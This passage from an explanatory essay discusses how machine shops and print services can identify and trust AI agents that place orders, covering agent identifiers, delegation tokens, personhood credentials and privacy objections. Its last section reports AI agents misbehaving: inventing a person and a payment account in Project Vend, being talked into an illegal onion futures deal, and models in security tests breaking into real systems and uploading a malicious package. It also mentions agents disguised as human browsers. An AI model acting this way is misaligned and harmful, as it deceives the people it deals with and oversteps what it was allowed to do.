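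These rules are designed to decide who pays for a mistake. They work reasonably well for a misdrilled bracket, where the loss is $64 and everyone involved has a bank account. They do much less about a gun part that reaches the customer who wanted it, because that customer won't start a dispute. The payment record is then useful only if the police have another reason to look for it.

### Names for agents and proof of a person

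In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and co-authors proposed a broader system that would give each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, its own identifier, much as each aircraft has its own registration. A business dealing with an agent could use the identifier to look up its safety certifications and find out whom to contact if it malfunctions. Investigators could use it as a starting point after an incident. The researchers thought identifiers were most justified where agents make payments or contact real people, and an agent ordering a part often does both.

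At present, a machinist may learn only that an agent is an AI. Anthropic requires consumer-facing agents that communicate directly with outside users to disclose that they are AI, but not which model they use or which company made it. The machinist would know to be careful but not whom to call.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) places identifiers within a larger set of tools. One, identity binding, links an agent's actions to a person or company that the law can hold responsible. Others would let people report incidents or reverse an agent's actions. A broker could cancel an order before the shop cuts the metal, but no system can undo the order once the part has reached the customer, so identity binding matters more than reversal in manufacturing.

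Tobin South and colleagues described one way to make that link in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). They proposed extending the standards that let people log in to one website with an account from another. The agent would carry one token that identifies the user, one that describes the agent, and one that records what the user has allowed the agent to do. A print service could check all three before giving a price. It could refuse an agent that was allowed to request quotes but not to buy.

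*Personhood Credentials* (2024), by Steven Adler and co-authors, proposes that governments or other trusted bodies issue credentials with which people can prove online that they are human without revealing their names. This would make it harder for one person or AI system to open many accounts. Such a credential is less suitable for an order that might need investigating, because it hides the name the police would want. A seller of gun parts also has to know whether this particular customer has a licence. The holder could lend the credential to an agent, so it would not prove that a person had read the order.

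Privacy is one of the main objections to these controls. Specialists at c't argue that shopping agents already need so much information about people's preferences and past purchases that they are hard to reconcile with European data protection law. An identifier that follows an agent from shop to shop could add to that information, although formats that reveal only selected details would help. A business may also have good reasons to hide a new product from its suppliers, and a list of every part its agents bought would reveal a lot about the product.

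Some companies object on commercial grounds. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity had disguised its shopping agent as an ordinary web browser. Perplexity replied that an agent working for a user should have the same permissions as the user, and accused Amazon of wanting shoppers to keep seeing its advertisements. Perplexity's objection has some merit, because a shop that can recognise agents can block a competitor's as well as dangerous ones. Its position seems reasonable for groceries but less convincing for custom parts, where the user may be the only person who could notice that something has gone wrong.

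Identifiers also help only to the extent that agents use them. Someone running an open-weight model at home can leave the identifier out, or have the agent connect through a browser and appear to be a person. If sellers required identifiers from agents but asked nothing of human customers, operators with something to hide would have a reason to pass their agents off as people. To avoid this, sellers have to ask the same questions about a suspicious part whoever appears to be ordering it.

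### An agent's word

A print service that tries to save money by asking the agent whether an order is legitimate may get an unreliable answer. In spring 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, in an experiment called Project Vend. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people from Andon Labs supplied and shelved the goods. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube, the model stocked metal cubes and sold some at a loss. For a time it told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist. It also described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent person at Andon Labs, and its replies sounded annoyed when a real employee pointed this out.

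Newer models ran the shop better in a second phase later that year, but they were still easy to talk into mistakes. One employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The agents were willing until someone else pointed out that the United States has banned onion futures since 1958. If a machinist asks an agent whether it has the right licence or who approved the drawing, the agent could answer confidently without ever having checked.

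The more serious evidence is in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In four incidents, Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned but found no attempt to conceal it in these four cases.

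The models' lack of concealment is encouraging, but it doesn't help a shop much. An agent that believes it is in a test may sincerely but wrongly tell the shop that nobody will ever use the part. A shop worried about an order needs to reach a person through a channel the agent doesn't control, such as a telephone number on the account.
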